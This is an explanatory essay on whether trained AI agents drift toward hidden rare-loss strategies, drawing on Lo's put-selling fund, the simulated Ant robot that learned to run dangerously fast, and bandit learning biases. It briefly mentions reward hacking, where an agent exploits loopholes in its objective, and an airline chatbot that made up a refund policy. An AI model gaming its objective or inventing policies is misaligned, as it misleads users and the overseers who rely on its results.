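# Have trained AI agents drifted toward hidden tail risk? The evidence, case by case

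## What hidden tail exposure is and what would count as evidence of drift

A strategy has hidden tail exposure when it risks a rare, large loss that the results used to train or judge it do not show or do not fully count. The "tail" is the far end of a probability distribution, where the extreme and improbable outcomes lie. A company that sells earthquake insurance through ten years without an earthquake records ten years of profit, but its exposure is the same as on its first day. Investors have worried about this pattern for decades. It is now also a concern for artificial intelligence, because developers train many AI systems on a numerical score from a limited number of trials, which may not include the rare event.

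An agent is a system that chooses actions, such as a program that trades shares or steers a simulated robot. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose them. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In finance, the reward typically reflects profit and loss, risk-adjusted returns or trading costs, according to a CFA Institute chapter on reinforcement learning.

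The usual aim is a high expected return, the average reward over all outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities. Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write it as J(π) = E[R(θ, π)], where π is the policy, θ stands for conditions the agent cannot observe (such as a gust of wind or an error in a robot's estimate of its own position), and R is the total reward under those conditions. They call an improbable θ a "significant rare event" if its reward or penalty is large enough to alter J, and so change which policy is best.

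Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that two policies can earn the same mean reward and still differ greatly in their rare outcomes. The concern here is negative skew, meaning many small gains and a few large losses. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the bad end of a distribution by averaging the loss over the worst share of outcomes. At level 95% it averages the worst 5%. At level 1% it averages the worst 99%, which comes close to the plain mean.

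Drift means that an exposure grows as optimization continues. A strategy that has a tail exposure from the start and keeps it unchanged for years has not drifted.

### A worked example

Suppose a strategy gains 1 with probability 99% and loses 150 with probability 1%. Its expected return is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 150 = −0.51 per trial. A safe option that returns 0 is better.

If the strategy is run 100 times, the chance that no loss occurs is 0.99^100, about 37%. The record is then 100 gains in a row with an average of +1, and anyone who goes by it will prefer the strategy to the safe option. If ten such strategies each get 100 independent trials, the chance that at least one has a flawless record is 1 − 0.63^10, about 99%.

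Estimating CVaR from the same record does not help. The true CVaR at level 95% is a loss of 29.2, because the worst 5% of outcomes are the 1% that lose 150 and another 4% that gain 1. In a record of 100 trials with no losses, the worst five results are all gains of 1, so the estimated CVaR is a gain of 1. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, describe the general difficulty that fewer observations enter the estimate at higher levels.

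The strategy breaks even when the loss has a probability of 1/151, or 0.66%, so a judge has to tell 1% from 0.66%. Estimating a probability p with a standard error of s takes p(1 − p)/s² observations. With s set to half the gap between 1% and 0.66%, that is roughly 3,500 trials. The finance professor Andrew Lo applied the same formula to a hypothetical event with a true 5% chance of happening in any given year. In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (2001), he calculated that estimating this chance with a standard error of one percentage point takes 475 years of data.

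### The argument for drift

The argument that optimization pushes agents toward such strategies goes in steps.

1. Training, or a person choosing among finished agents, judges each policy on a finite number of trials.
2. If the loss is rare enough, most records do not contain it. Make the loss in the example ten times rarer and ten times larger (0.1%, 1,500) and the expected return hardly moves, at −0.50, while the chance of a flawless 100 trials rises from 37% to 90%.
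3. A record without the loss overstates the policy, which then ranks above better alternatives such as the safe option.
4. The more candidates there are, the likelier it is that at least one has a flawless record.
5. Where the policy also sets the size of its bets, a flawless sample favours the larger bet: a version that gains 2 and loses 300 scores twice as well. The next round of optimization starts from that winner, and the exposure grows.

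The fourth step is an example of the winner's curse. Lo calculated that among funds with no skill, whose true Sharpe ratio (the average return above the riskless rate, divided by its standard deviation) is zero, the best of five will show a ratio of 1.16 on average and the best of thirty 2.04. Automated search makes the pool much larger. *VST* (2026) describes an agent-driven search for trading strategies in which the best 20 of 852 candidate portfolios had a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71, and notes that the breadth of the search inflates this figure. By the paper's approximation, the best of 852 worthless candidates would on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above zero.

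Using separate data to choose a policy and to evaluate it removes part of this problem. When the same data serve both purposes, optimization tends to select positive errors that come from noise, according to *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026). Separate data remove that bias but help much less in detecting a rare loss. A fresh set of 100 trials would expose the original strategy 63% of the time, but would expose the version with a 0.1% chance of loss only about 10% of the time.

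The third step is weaker than it looks, because a symmetric gamble with a wide spread can also have a lucky run and may well rank first if the judge looks only at average gain. Negative skew still has two advantages. First, a symmetric gamble with a negative mean finishes ahead in at most half of all records, compared with 90% for the strategy with the 0.1% loss. Second, many judges reward steadiness. The Sharpe ratio, for example, divides by the spread of results, which is zero for a flawless record.

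The fifth step depends on where the trials come from. Optimizing harder on one fixed sample makes the problem worse, while fresh trials reduce it. After 1,000 fresh trials the original strategy still beats the safe option about 13% of the time, and after 10,000 it almost never does. An agent that trains on millions of new trials should therefore unlearn a 1% loss, so the argument applies to it only for events that are rare on the scale of its whole training. Paul and colleagues directly support the earlier steps, writing that significant rare events may not appear during learning at all, and that training can then converge to a highly suboptimal policy. The claim that an exposure keeps growing goes further than this.

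Training can also push an agent toward hidden tail risk when its score leaves out losses, and no amount of data fixes this. If a manager receives a fifth of every gain and pays nothing toward a loss, the strategy in the worked example earns the manager about 0.2 per trial indefinitely, while the client loses 0.51 before fees. Foster and Young (2007) showed in *The Hedge Fund Game* that unskilled managers can game any fee structure that has no penalty for underperformance. A reward function that ignores losses in the same way would train an agent toward the same strategy even if the loss occurred every week.

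### The fund that sold crash insurance

The best-known financial example of hidden tail exposure is Capital Decimation Partners, a fund that Lo invented. Its whole strategy was to sell put options on the S&P 500. A put pays its holder if the index falls below a set level by a set date, and the seller collects a premium for taking that risk. Lo set the level about 7% below the market, used options that expired within three months, and tested the strategy on actual prices from January 1992 to December 1999 with $10 million of starting capital.

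| 1992–1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Total return | 2,721.3% | 367.1% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months, of 96 | 6 | 36 |

The fund lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, when Russia's default shook the markets, but it had recovered those losses by the end of November. Its eight-year record included this crisis and still, in Lo's words, "would be the envy of most managers". He describes the losses of such a strategy as infrequent but extreme.

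Disclosing the positions would not necessarily have helped. Lo described a second fund that traded only shares, buying as a price fell and selling as it rose, in amounts that reproduced the payoff of a sold put. An investor who received weekly reports on 500 such holdings would see what looked like ordinary contrarian trading.

The example is limited evidence about trained agents because Lo chose the strategy himself, rather than a learning process finding it, and he calls selling such options a known trick of unscrupulous managers. The later theory does apply to agents, since it concerns any judge who sees only results. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers on performance alone, even with deferred bonuses and clawbacks, unless investors can also see positions and strategies.

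### The case that the drift is mostly theorized

Skeptics accept the arithmetic but doubt that it describes much of what happens, mainly because there are few cases. Few published agents show a tail exposure that training first produced and then enlarged, and related work on dangerous optimization also relies heavily on theory. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based objective will tend to produce catastrophe. They also observe that most known examples of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole in its objective, are benign. Their proof supports the drift argument only indirectly, because it concerns a wrong objective rather than a missing rare event.

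Ordinary overfitting explains many disappointing results without any hidden tail risk. A trading strategy normally does worse on new data than on the data used to develop it. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) gives a formula for how much worse, and in its example a strategy with a ten-year backtest keeps on average only 30% of its Sharpe ratio. An agent that did well in testing and worse in use may therefore only have been overfitted.

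Inconsistency explains other cases. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split language models' errors into bias, a consistent pull toward the same wrong result, and variance, the scatter between repeated attempts. They took at least 30 samples per question on science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. They therefore expect AI systems to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The models they tested (Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family) are no longer the newest. A random accident can also be a large, rare loss that no test revealed, but it is not one that training selected.

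Measurements of risk appetite do not show a drift toward recklessness either. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered fifteen OpenAI models from five generations a choice between a sure sum and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The full-size models moved from risk aversion toward risk neutrality and stopped about there, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 were more risk-averse than other recent models. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because every bet had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues say that very improbable extreme outcomes need separate study. Also, an agent that maximizes expected value would refuse the strategy in the worked example if someone told it the odds, whereas the drift argument is about odds that never showed up in the trials.

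People who believe agents have drifted can reasonably argue that we should expect few known cases, because ordinary tests miss hidden tail exposure. But that argument would excuse any lack of evidence, so the claim of drift needs criteria that a case could fail to meet.

### Four tests, and what can pass for drift

Four tests serve here: whether an exposure was learned, hidden, growing and harmful.

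An exposure is learned if optimization produced it. The best evidence of this is a comparison of one agent before and after training, or of two agents that differ only in how they were trained.

Tail exposure is hidden if the measure in use misses it, and showing this takes a second measure that is better at catching rare events. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that such estimates usually come from importance sampling (drawing the rare cases more often than they occur, then reweighting the results) or from extrapolation beyond the worst outcomes on record. Pérez Mendoza and Godin give an example of the disagreement between measures to look for. They trained policies to hedge against market losses, some with an ordinary estimate of CVaR and some with an estimate that extrapolates the tail. The two kinds behaved much alike in normal conditions, and only an evaluation on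 extreme scenarios showed that the second kind had lower losses.

Hidden tail exposure is growing if more optimization makes it larger. Showing this takes measurements at several stages of training, or across agents with different amounts of training, so a single measurement of a finished agent is not enough. Growth in real-world losses does not show it either, because losses can grow for other reasons. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, finds signs of a thickening tail in the incident record, from an airline chatbot that made up a refund policy to a lawsuit over false AI search results and tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. It attributes this to people using AI for more consequential things, which could happen even if the model never changed.

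Tail exposure is harmful if the strategy loses on average when rare events are counted at their true frequency. If the loss in the example were 50 instead of 150, the expected return would be +0.49. The outcomes would still have negative skew, but the strategy would be worth having, at least for someone who could survive the loss. Lo makes the same allowance for catastrophe reinsurers, who take on tail risk knowingly and hold reserves against it.

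The effect of a prompt can look like drift from outside. Mikaelson and colleagues found that the sum at which Claude Opus 5 was indifferent between the safe and the risky choice moved by about 1.5 tokens, on a 20-token gamble, depending on whether the eleven choices appeared together or one at a time. The same change had no effect on the other three frontier models in that test. If a few words of instruction bring out the risky behaviour and a few others remove it, the wording may be the cause.

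A programming error can also create hidden tail exposure. An agent whose order-size field drops a decimal point will place bets ten times too large and may profit from them for months. Optimization plays no part in this exposure unless training later rewards the agent for using the error.

Developers may also want the risk. Ramasubramanian and colleagues built a training objective that gives extra weight to rare, high-reward attempts, because a user who can draw many answers and keep the best one benefits from an occasional excellent result. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for the opposite, training systems that would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. An agent that takes long shots after training on the first objective has learned its risk-taking, so it passes one test. But if its developers measured the downside and accepted it, the risk is not hidden.

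## A simulated ant robot that learned to run too fast

Ant is a simulated four-legged robot in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers use to test learning algorithms. Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018) added a risk of joint damage to Ant in *Contextual Policy Optimisation*, an early draft of their paper on significant rare events. The robot's reward is proportional to its speed, but speeds above 2 (in the simulator's units) carry a 5% chance of damage. Damage brings a large penalty and ends the episode, meaning one run from the starting position.

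Paul and colleagues trained the robot with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard policy-gradient method. In each iteration, a policy-gradient method runs the current policy, estimates which small change to it would raise the average reward, and makes that change. TRPO also limits how much the policy can change in one iteration. Each iteration used a batch of 12,500 time steps. They repeated the training from 10 random starts.

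The robot improved at first, but then its true expected return, which counts damage at its real 5% frequency, fell sharply. This happened after about 1,000 iterations in the draft and about 750 in the paper published in 2019. Paul and colleagues explain that the policies had begun to run above a speed of 2. In 100 sample runs of the finished policies, the robot exceeded that speed roughly half the time. An unlucky start does not explain the bad result, since the middle half of the ten final returns lay between −1,747 and −1,585.

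The table gives the median final return for Ant and for two other tasks with rare events.

| Training method | Ant (rare damage) | Cliff Walker (rare fall) | Half Cheetah (rare bonus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TRPO | −1,669 | −136 | 1,071 |
| EPOpt (trains on the extreme outcomes in each batch) | −1,607 | 282 | 4,066 |
| Random frequency of the rare event | 576 | 359 | 2,133 |
| FPO (chooses the frequency of the rare event) | 674 | 442 | 5,464 |

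### How often the robot met the damage

The 5% chance applies to each episode, not to each time step. In the formal set-up, the simulator draws its hidden conditions once, at the start of an episode. So in 5% of episodes the robot has a joint that will break if it passes speed 2, and in the other 95% it can run at any speed without breaking one. A 5% chance at every step would fit the results poorly, because a robot that spent half of the 12,500 steps in a batch above speed 2 would break a joint roughly 300 times, which is not a rare event.

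The share of batches without damage depends on the length of an episode, which Paul and colleagues do not state. The estimates below assume that the robot passes speed 2 at some point in every episode. If episodes last 1,000 steps, a batch holds 12 or 13 of them, and a little over half of all batches contain no damage (0.95^12 is 54%). If they last 500 steps, a batch holds 25 and the share without damage is 28%. At 250 steps it is 8%.

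These figures show that the robot did experience the loss during training. With 500-step episodes, an average batch contains 1.25 damaged runs, or more than 300 over 250 iterations. Paul and colleagues write that damage is too rare in ordinary training for the robot to learn that higher speeds are not worth it. They must mean that each batch contained too little damage.

### Why the batches did not teach it to slow down

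Part of the answer is the size of the penalty, which Paul and colleagues do not give but which can be roughly estimated from the returns in the table. If F is the return of an undamaged fast run and P is the loss in a damaged run, then 0.95F − 0.05P = −1,669. F must have been at least 674, the return of the best careful policy in the table, or training would not have favoured fast running. P is therefore at least about 46,000, almost 70 times a careful robot's return for a whole episode.

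With a 5% chance of losing 46,000, a single episode's return has a standard deviation of about 10,000. The average over 25 episodes still has a standard deviation of about 2,000, three times the careful policy's return. The estimate of which change would improve the policy comes from the same episodes, so it is just as noisy.

Over enough batches, the penalty counts in full, so this noise is not bias. *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes the same problem in self-driving cars. Nearly all driving data is uneventful and adds little to the estimate, while most of what the car needs to learn comes from rare crashes and near misses. The estimate is right on average, but its variance is large enough to mislead learning. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) had already warned that extremely improbable corner cases could produce bad policies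 for this reason.

In a batch without damage, faster runs earn more across all 25 episodes, so the estimate is clear and the policy becomes a little faster. In a batch with damage, the one or two damaged episodes outweigh all the others. Training then makes the robot less likely to repeat whatever it did before the penalty, including leg movements that had nothing to do with its speed, even though most of the other episodes reached the same speed without harm. The correct lesson, to slow down, is mixed with many accidental ones. A damaged run also ends early, so it supplies fewer steps to learn from.

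TRPO probably makes this worse because it limits how much each update can change the policy, so a loss of 46,000 cannot move the policy further than a small gain can. The steps toward speed are consistent and add up, while many of the noisier steps away from it cancel out. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, and Paul and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

The result also shows that a loss can occur many times during training without the agent learning about it. In the earlier worked example, 10,000 fresh trials were enough to reveal a 1% loss, but only if all of them were averaged. By iteration 1,000 the Ant had run for 12.5 million steps with a loss five times as likely. But TRPO estimates each change from one batch and then discards that batch, so it never pools the evidence that would reveal the loss.

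Cliff Walker, the simplest of the three tasks, provides a useful control. An agent moves along a line and earns more reward the further along it stands, but falling off a cliff, whose exact position changes from episode to episode, carries a penalty of 50,000. Under ordinary training, the middle half of the results ran from about −1,479 to 243, so some starts ended well and others very badly. When Paul and colleagues set the penalty to zero but still let the cliff move, ordinary training became far more stable and learned a good policy.

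### Making the damage more common

The most effective remedy was to damage the robot more often during training, which developers can do because the probability of damage is a setting in the simulator. Even a crude version, in which Paul and colleagues drew that probability at random between 0 and 1, gave a median return of 576, compared with −1,669 for ordinary training. Constant probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 also helped.

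Their own method, fingerprint policy optimisation (FPO), chooses the probability afresh at each iteration:

1. It trains the current policy for one TRPO step, with the damage probability it has chosen.
2. It tests the new policy both with a breakable joint and without one, and weights the two results by their true probabilities of 5% and 95%.
3. It records how much that choice of probability improved the policy.
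4. A statistical model uses the records so far to predict which probability will help most next time.

The model cannot take in a neural network with thousands of parameters, so FPO gives it a short summary called a "fingerprint". The fingerprint is the average and spread of either the robot's positions and speeds or its actions. On Ant, FPO settled on a damage probability of about 0.5, which is also the random method's average. This explains why the two methods did about equally well.

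Training with the wrong probabilities distorts what the agent learns, and FPO does not correct for this. The distortion does little harm on Ant, because the best policy is to stay below speed 2 whether damage occurs in 5% or 50% of episodes. A bigger limitation is that developers must know that joints can break and how often they do, and must be able to break them on demand. They can't use this method to make a tail risk more frequent in training if they don't know the risk exists.

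On Ant, EPOpt's return fell about as far as that of ordinary training, even though the method looks like the natural remedy. Rajeswaran and colleagues published it in 2017 to train robust policies. It updates the policy using only the worst share of the episodes in each batch, which amounts to optimizing CVaR. But it samples damage at its true frequency. If a batch contains no damage, its worst episodes are just the slow ones, and learning from them can push the robot to go faster.

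Focusing on bad outcomes also throws away most of the data. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) tried a CVaR policy gradient on versions of Ant and Half Cheetah in which part of the track gave very noisy rewards. The robots did not learn to run and finished close to where they started. A policy that mixed a risk-averse component with an ordinary one learned to move away from the noisy part of the track.

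The tail extrapolation that Pérez Mendoza and Godin used for hedging would probably do little for Ant. It relies on moderately bad outcomes to estimate very bad ones, but when a joint holds, the robot's score doesn't show that the joint could have broken.

A developer who knows which outcomes are unacceptable can also use fixed rules to prevent them, instead of relying on training. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* splits the driving policy into a part that learns and a fixed part that imposes hard safety limits. For Ant, the fixed part would be a speed limiter.

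### The rare event can also be a bonus

Half Cheetah is a flat, two-legged robot in the same simulator. In 98% of episodes its target speed is 2, and it earns less the further it is from that speed. In the other 2% the target is 4 and there is a large bonus. Ordinary training produced policies that ignored the bonus and ran at almost exactly 2. They ended with a median return of 1,071, while FPO's policies ran at a range of speeds between 2 and 4 and earned 5,464.

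After Paul and colleagues reversed EPOpt so that it learned from the best episodes rather than the worst, it did better here than on Ant. Its median was 4,066, though the results varied widely between starts and it needed about five times as many samples as FPO. OFFER, an older method by Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), gradually changes how often each condition comes up in training to reduce the noise in the estimate. It reached only 1,097, so reducing noise evidently doesn't guarantee a better policy. Paul and colleagues could not run OFFER on Ant because it needs a complete model of how the environment changes from one step to the next.

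Ordinary training missed a rare penalty on one robot and a rare bonus on the other, so it seems to overlook rare events in general rather than favor strategies with negative skew. But even without a taste for risk, an agent that overlooks rare events will lean toward a strategy with small gains and a rare disaster over one with small losses and a rare jackpot, because it overrates the first and underrates the second.

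In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet, André and colleagues (2021) studied the bonus case in more detail. Their agent looks for a partner to cooperate with and can earn one reward of up to 50 per episode. Only some of the partners it meets are willing to cooperate. As the researchers made willing partners rarer, they lengthened the episodes so that an agent could still expect to meet about 100 willing partners. When every partner was willing, all the methods scored close to the maximum. When only one in ten was willing, PPO, a close relative of TRPO, averaged 35.7 with a large neural network and 24.9 with a small one. An evolution strategy, which tries small variations of a policy and keeps those that score well, averaged 46.2.

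That difference suggests the blindness comes from policy-gradient methods rather than from optimization in general, but the evolution strategy had an advantage it would not have on Ant. It scored each candidate on one whole episode, and every episode contained plenty of willing partners. On Ant, 95% of episodes contain no damage however fast the robot runs, so a score from one episode would usually favour the fast candidate.

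Ramasubramanian and colleagues built an objective that favours rare successes. In current generative models, it avoided poor solutions on tasks from maze navigation to code optimization. Like EPOpt on Ant, it can only reweight outcomes that appear in the samples.

### Later versions of the trap

There seem to be no published reruns of the Ant experiment with newer algorithms. The closest successor is a Half Cheetah task from *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which trains agents on a fixed set of recorded data. Above a speed limit, the robot has a 10% chance of a penalty of 70, representing the "rare but catastrophic event of the robot breaking". *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) used a task of this kind, with a speed limit of 4 and episodes of up to 200 steps. Agents trained to give more weight to bad outcomes did better than otherwise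 similar agents trained to maximize the average outcome.

This supports risk-sensitive training, but it doesn't repeat the Ant result. In the 2021 version, the chance of a penalty applies at every step. A robot that spends 22 steps above the speed limit has a 90% chance of at least one penalty, and one that spends 200 steps there should expect about 20. A batch of data from fast running would therefore almost certainly include penalties, whereas Ant was hard because a batch could miss them.

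*BCPPO* (2026) considers a loss in 5% of runs in the context of safety limits. Many safe-training methods assign a cost to harmful outcomes and require the average cost to stay at or below a limit. A policy with no cost in 95% of runs can meet that requirement even if its cost in the other 5% is 20 times the limit. *BCPPO* keeps the limit on the average and adds a warning signal for actions whose predicted cost depends heavily on how the predictor happened to be trained. This addresses a different problem from the one on Ant, where the average was terrible but the algorithm never had a good measurement of it.

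### Ant and the four tests

Ant clearly passes two of the tests. The exposure was learned, because the robot acquired it during training, and robots trained with the same algorithm did not acquire it when they met the damage more often. It was also harmful, because running fast lost more than 1,600 per episode on average, while running carefully earned several hundred.

But Paul and colleagues built the environment so that this could happen. They rewarded speed and put the danger where a faster robot would run into it. They also made the penalty much larger than it had to be for fast running to be a mistake. If a fast run without damage earns 1,000, a damaged run would have to lose about 5,500 for fast and careful running to earn the same on average, but the results imply a loss of about 52,000. This margin makes it clear that the fast policy was a mistake, but it also makes the estimates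 noisier. The experiment gives no evidence about how often a robot, or any other agent, meets a trap like this by chance. Learning rules also respond differently to rare losses, and some make agents too cautious instead.

The evidence that the risk grew during training is good but limited. Paul and colleagues tracked the expected return throughout training, so the decline comes from many measurements rather than one. But the risk could only grow so far. If a joint either will or won't break in a given episode, the risk reaches its full 5% once the robot passes speed 2 in every episode, and running faster or for longer adds no further risk of damage. Training took the robot over a threshold, which is a weaker kind of drift than a risk that keeps growing.

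The tail risk was hidden from the algorithm, which used one noisy batch at a time, but a person watching the training log would easily have found it. With 25 episodes per batch, the average return over 100 batches is accurate to within about 200, and the fast policy's return was about 2,300 below FPO's, so a plot of that average would have shown the robot getting worse.

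## Learning rules that drift toward caution instead

The ant robot never learned to slow down, because its training algorithm discarded each batch of results after one use. Simpler learning rules keep a running average of each option's rewards, and they often lead agents to make the opposite error of abandoning risky options too soon.

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes the hot stove effect, in which anyone who repeats what has worked ends up avoiding some options that only looked bad at first. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either. The paper offers the effect as another explanation for why people and organizations often seem risk-averse and resistant to change.

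### Why a bad first impression lasts

The mechanism needs a learner that sees results only for the options it chooses. The learner keeps choosing an option it overrates, and further results bring the estimate down, but it stops choosing an option it underrates, so that estimate stays low.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that this bias can arise even if the learner doesn't avoid the option completely. In his example, the option's payoffs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. A learner that starts with an average of +1 ends, on average, at 1/6, because ten new results dilute the lucky start. A learner that starts at −1 gets only one new result and ends, on average, at −2/3. Across all learners, the final average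 is −0.141, and 58.7% finish below the true value of zero. The bias grows with the spread of the payoffs and shrinks with more tries.

Denrell proved that if a better start leads to more tries, the average estimate is too low for any payoff distribution. The same holds for a learner that gives recent results more weight. A Bayesian learner, which starts from a correct prior belief and allows for the size of its sample, has no bias on average. Most such learners still end up underestimating, which Denrell proved for bell-curve payoffs and beliefs. In 10 million simulated runs with noisy payoffs, 57.7% of the Bayesian learners ended below the prior mean.

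### Epsilon-greedy learning

The clearest result for a commonly used algorithm concerns ε-greedy learning, a method for the bandit problem. In this problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines. In each round, an ε-greedy learner picks at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the option with the best average payoff so far.

Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, proved that this rule can become perfectly risk-averse without being designed to. Over time, the chance that the learner picks the safe option approaches 100%, even when a risky option pays just as much on average. The theorem assumes that the safe option always pays the same amount, and that the other options have symmetric, continuous payoffs with averages no higher than that amount. It also assumes that ε shrinks toward zero,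 but slowly enough that the learner never stops exploring for good (ε = 1/t in round t satisfies this).

The proof follows the running total of the risky option's payoffs, measured against a safe option with a payoff of 0. While the total is above zero, the learner picks the risky option in nearly every round, so the total changes quickly and soon falls back below zero. There, it changes only when the learner picks the risky option at random, so it moves slowly and stays below zero almost all the time.

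Haupt and Narayanan then ran simulations, with 100 runs for each setting, to test how far the result extends. The learner was still risk-averse when the risky payoffs were asymmetric. It was also risk-averse when no option was riskless, though not perfectly so. When the risky option was better, with payoffs between −1 and 1.2 against a sure 0, the learner still showed a large bias toward the safe option before it corrected itself. These simulations don't settle the case of hidden tail exposure, because their asymmetric payoffs had rare large gains rather than rare large losses.

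Attempts to repair the rule support the explanation. Dividing each reward by the square root of the probability of choosing that option makes the learner risk-neutral, at least when there are two options with equal average rewards, one of them is riskless, and the learner explores enough. Dividing by the full probability removes the bias from the estimates entirely, but in simulation it made the learner risk-seeking. Adding a large enough bonus for rarely tried options makes the learner risk-neutral with any number of options.

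Few tests have used deep networks. The closest one is in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which trained five R2D2 agents (networks with a memory) on many bandit problems, each with one safe and one risky option, so that the agents could adapt their choices within a 20-round episode. Four agents had a built-in attitude to risk. The fifth was meant to be risk-neutral but appeared slightly risk-averse by the last round. That fits the hot stove effect, but the evidence is a small deviation in one agent, and other features of the training could have produced it.

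### The worked example with a learner that remembers

A learner that keeps running averages will at first prefer the worked example's strategy (a 99% chance of gaining 1, a 1% chance of losing 150) to the safe option. On average, the first loss comes on the 100th try. If it comes then, the running average drops from 1 to (99 − 150)/100 = −0.51, and the learner switches to the safe option.

If the first loss comes later than the 151st try, which happens 22% of the time, the average stays positive and the learner keeps betting. Later losses then pull the average toward its true value of −0.51. Across all cases, the learner leaves after about 170 tries on average. Haupt and Narayanan's main theorem does not cover this bet because its payoffs are neither symmetric nor continuous, but a supporting result does. They sketch a proof that ε-greedy learning eventually stops choosing any option with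 a lower average than the best one, except in random picks that become increasingly rare.

Leaving is the right decision here. The hot stove effect appears in the version that loses only 50, where staying is the better choice. A learner that leaves for good once its average falls below zero abandons that version about half the time, usually because its first loss comes within 50 tries.

Random exploration can bring the learner back to the risky option, but how soon depends heavily on the exploration rate ε. Suppose the loss of 50 comes on the 20th try. The learner then needs 31 gains in a row to bring its average for that option back to zero. With two options and ε fixed at 10%, it tries the risky one by chance in 5% of rounds, so recovery takes about 620 rounds. With ε = 1/t, recovery takes on the order of 10^28 rounds.

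Before the first loss, the same learner overrates the bet. Denrell's proof that *most* learners underestimate an option, a separate claim from the average estimate being too low, requires symmetric payoffs. With the 99%/1% bet, 61% of learners have seen only gains after 50 tries, and all of those learners overrate it. In *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), Denrell had already shown that adaptive learners can come to prefer a sure thing to a symmetric gamble with the same average, but that they can become risk-seeking if the gamble has negative skew. Hidden tail risk typically has negative skew, so the drift toward caution is weakest where it would be most useful.

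### When the loss does not correct the learner

The correction fails most simply when the loss doesn't arrive in time. The chance of having seen no loss falls to 5% only after about three times the average wait for one, which is 3,000 tries for the version of the strategy that loses 1,500 with probability 0.1%. The learner must also still be learning when the loss comes. If a developer trains an agent for 1,000 tries and then freezes its policy, there is a 37% chance that the agent has never seen a loss, and later losses won't change its behaviour.

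A loss can also end the agent. A trader that has 100 in its account and loses 150 has no next round in which to be more careful, whereas the ant robot could start a new episode after it broke a joint. When agents can't restart, the loss removes those that would have learned from it, and the only survivors are agents that never had such a loss.

Selection among agents can have the same effect even when no agent is ruined. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of the learner for 100 rounds each and keeps the copy with the best average. About 634 copies will have met the loss, and nearly all of those will have switched to the safe option. Their records are poor, so the developer discards them and picks from the 366 or so that have not met the loss. The process therefore selects for risk, even though the learning rule moves each copy toward caution.

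Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) describe this conflict in general terms in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* They proved that sampling an option more often when it does well, as ε-greedy learning does, biases its average downward. Stopping the experiment when results look good biases the average upward. For example, if someone flips a fair coin until the first head, the share of heads will be 69% on average. Choosing which option to report because it did well also biases its average upward. The net bias can go either way. For one bandit algorithm, lil'UCB, they proved that the average of the option it picks can be too high, even though its sampling biases averages downward. If a developer stops testing an agent once it clears a performance bar, then launches the best of several, the launched agent's measured performance is subject to both upward biases.

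How much a learner remembers also matters. Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* compares the effect with people's tendency to rely on small samples. In the worked example, that tendency favours the risky bet, because anyone who looks only at the last ten results sees no loss 90% of the time. An algorithm that moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new result has a similar weakness. After a long run of gains, the loss of 150 drops its estimate from 1 to −14.1, but 26 gains in a row make the estimate positive again. With ε fixed at 10%, the algorithm will probably return to the bet within several hundred rounds, and will leave it again after the next loss.

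Denrell's 2007 model also implies that a learner takes more risk if it can see the payoffs of options it passed up. In the worked example, a learner that stops after a loss on the 100th try but keeps watching has a 60% chance of seeing 51 gains in a row, which bring its average back to zero. An agent that trains on recorded market prices is often in this position, since the record shows what every trade would have earned. Such an agent avoids the hot stove effect but also loses the protection that the effect gives against bad bets.

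### Cautious learners have a rare large loss of their own

Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied bandit algorithms tuned to minimize expected regret, the reward a learner loses on average compared with always choosing the best option. For the best algorithms, expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Fan and Glynn proved that for many standard families of payoffs, any algorithm this good must have a very heavy tail of bad runs. Roughly, a regret ten times as large is only ten times less likely, up to runs in which the learner spends a fixed share of its rounds on the wrong option.

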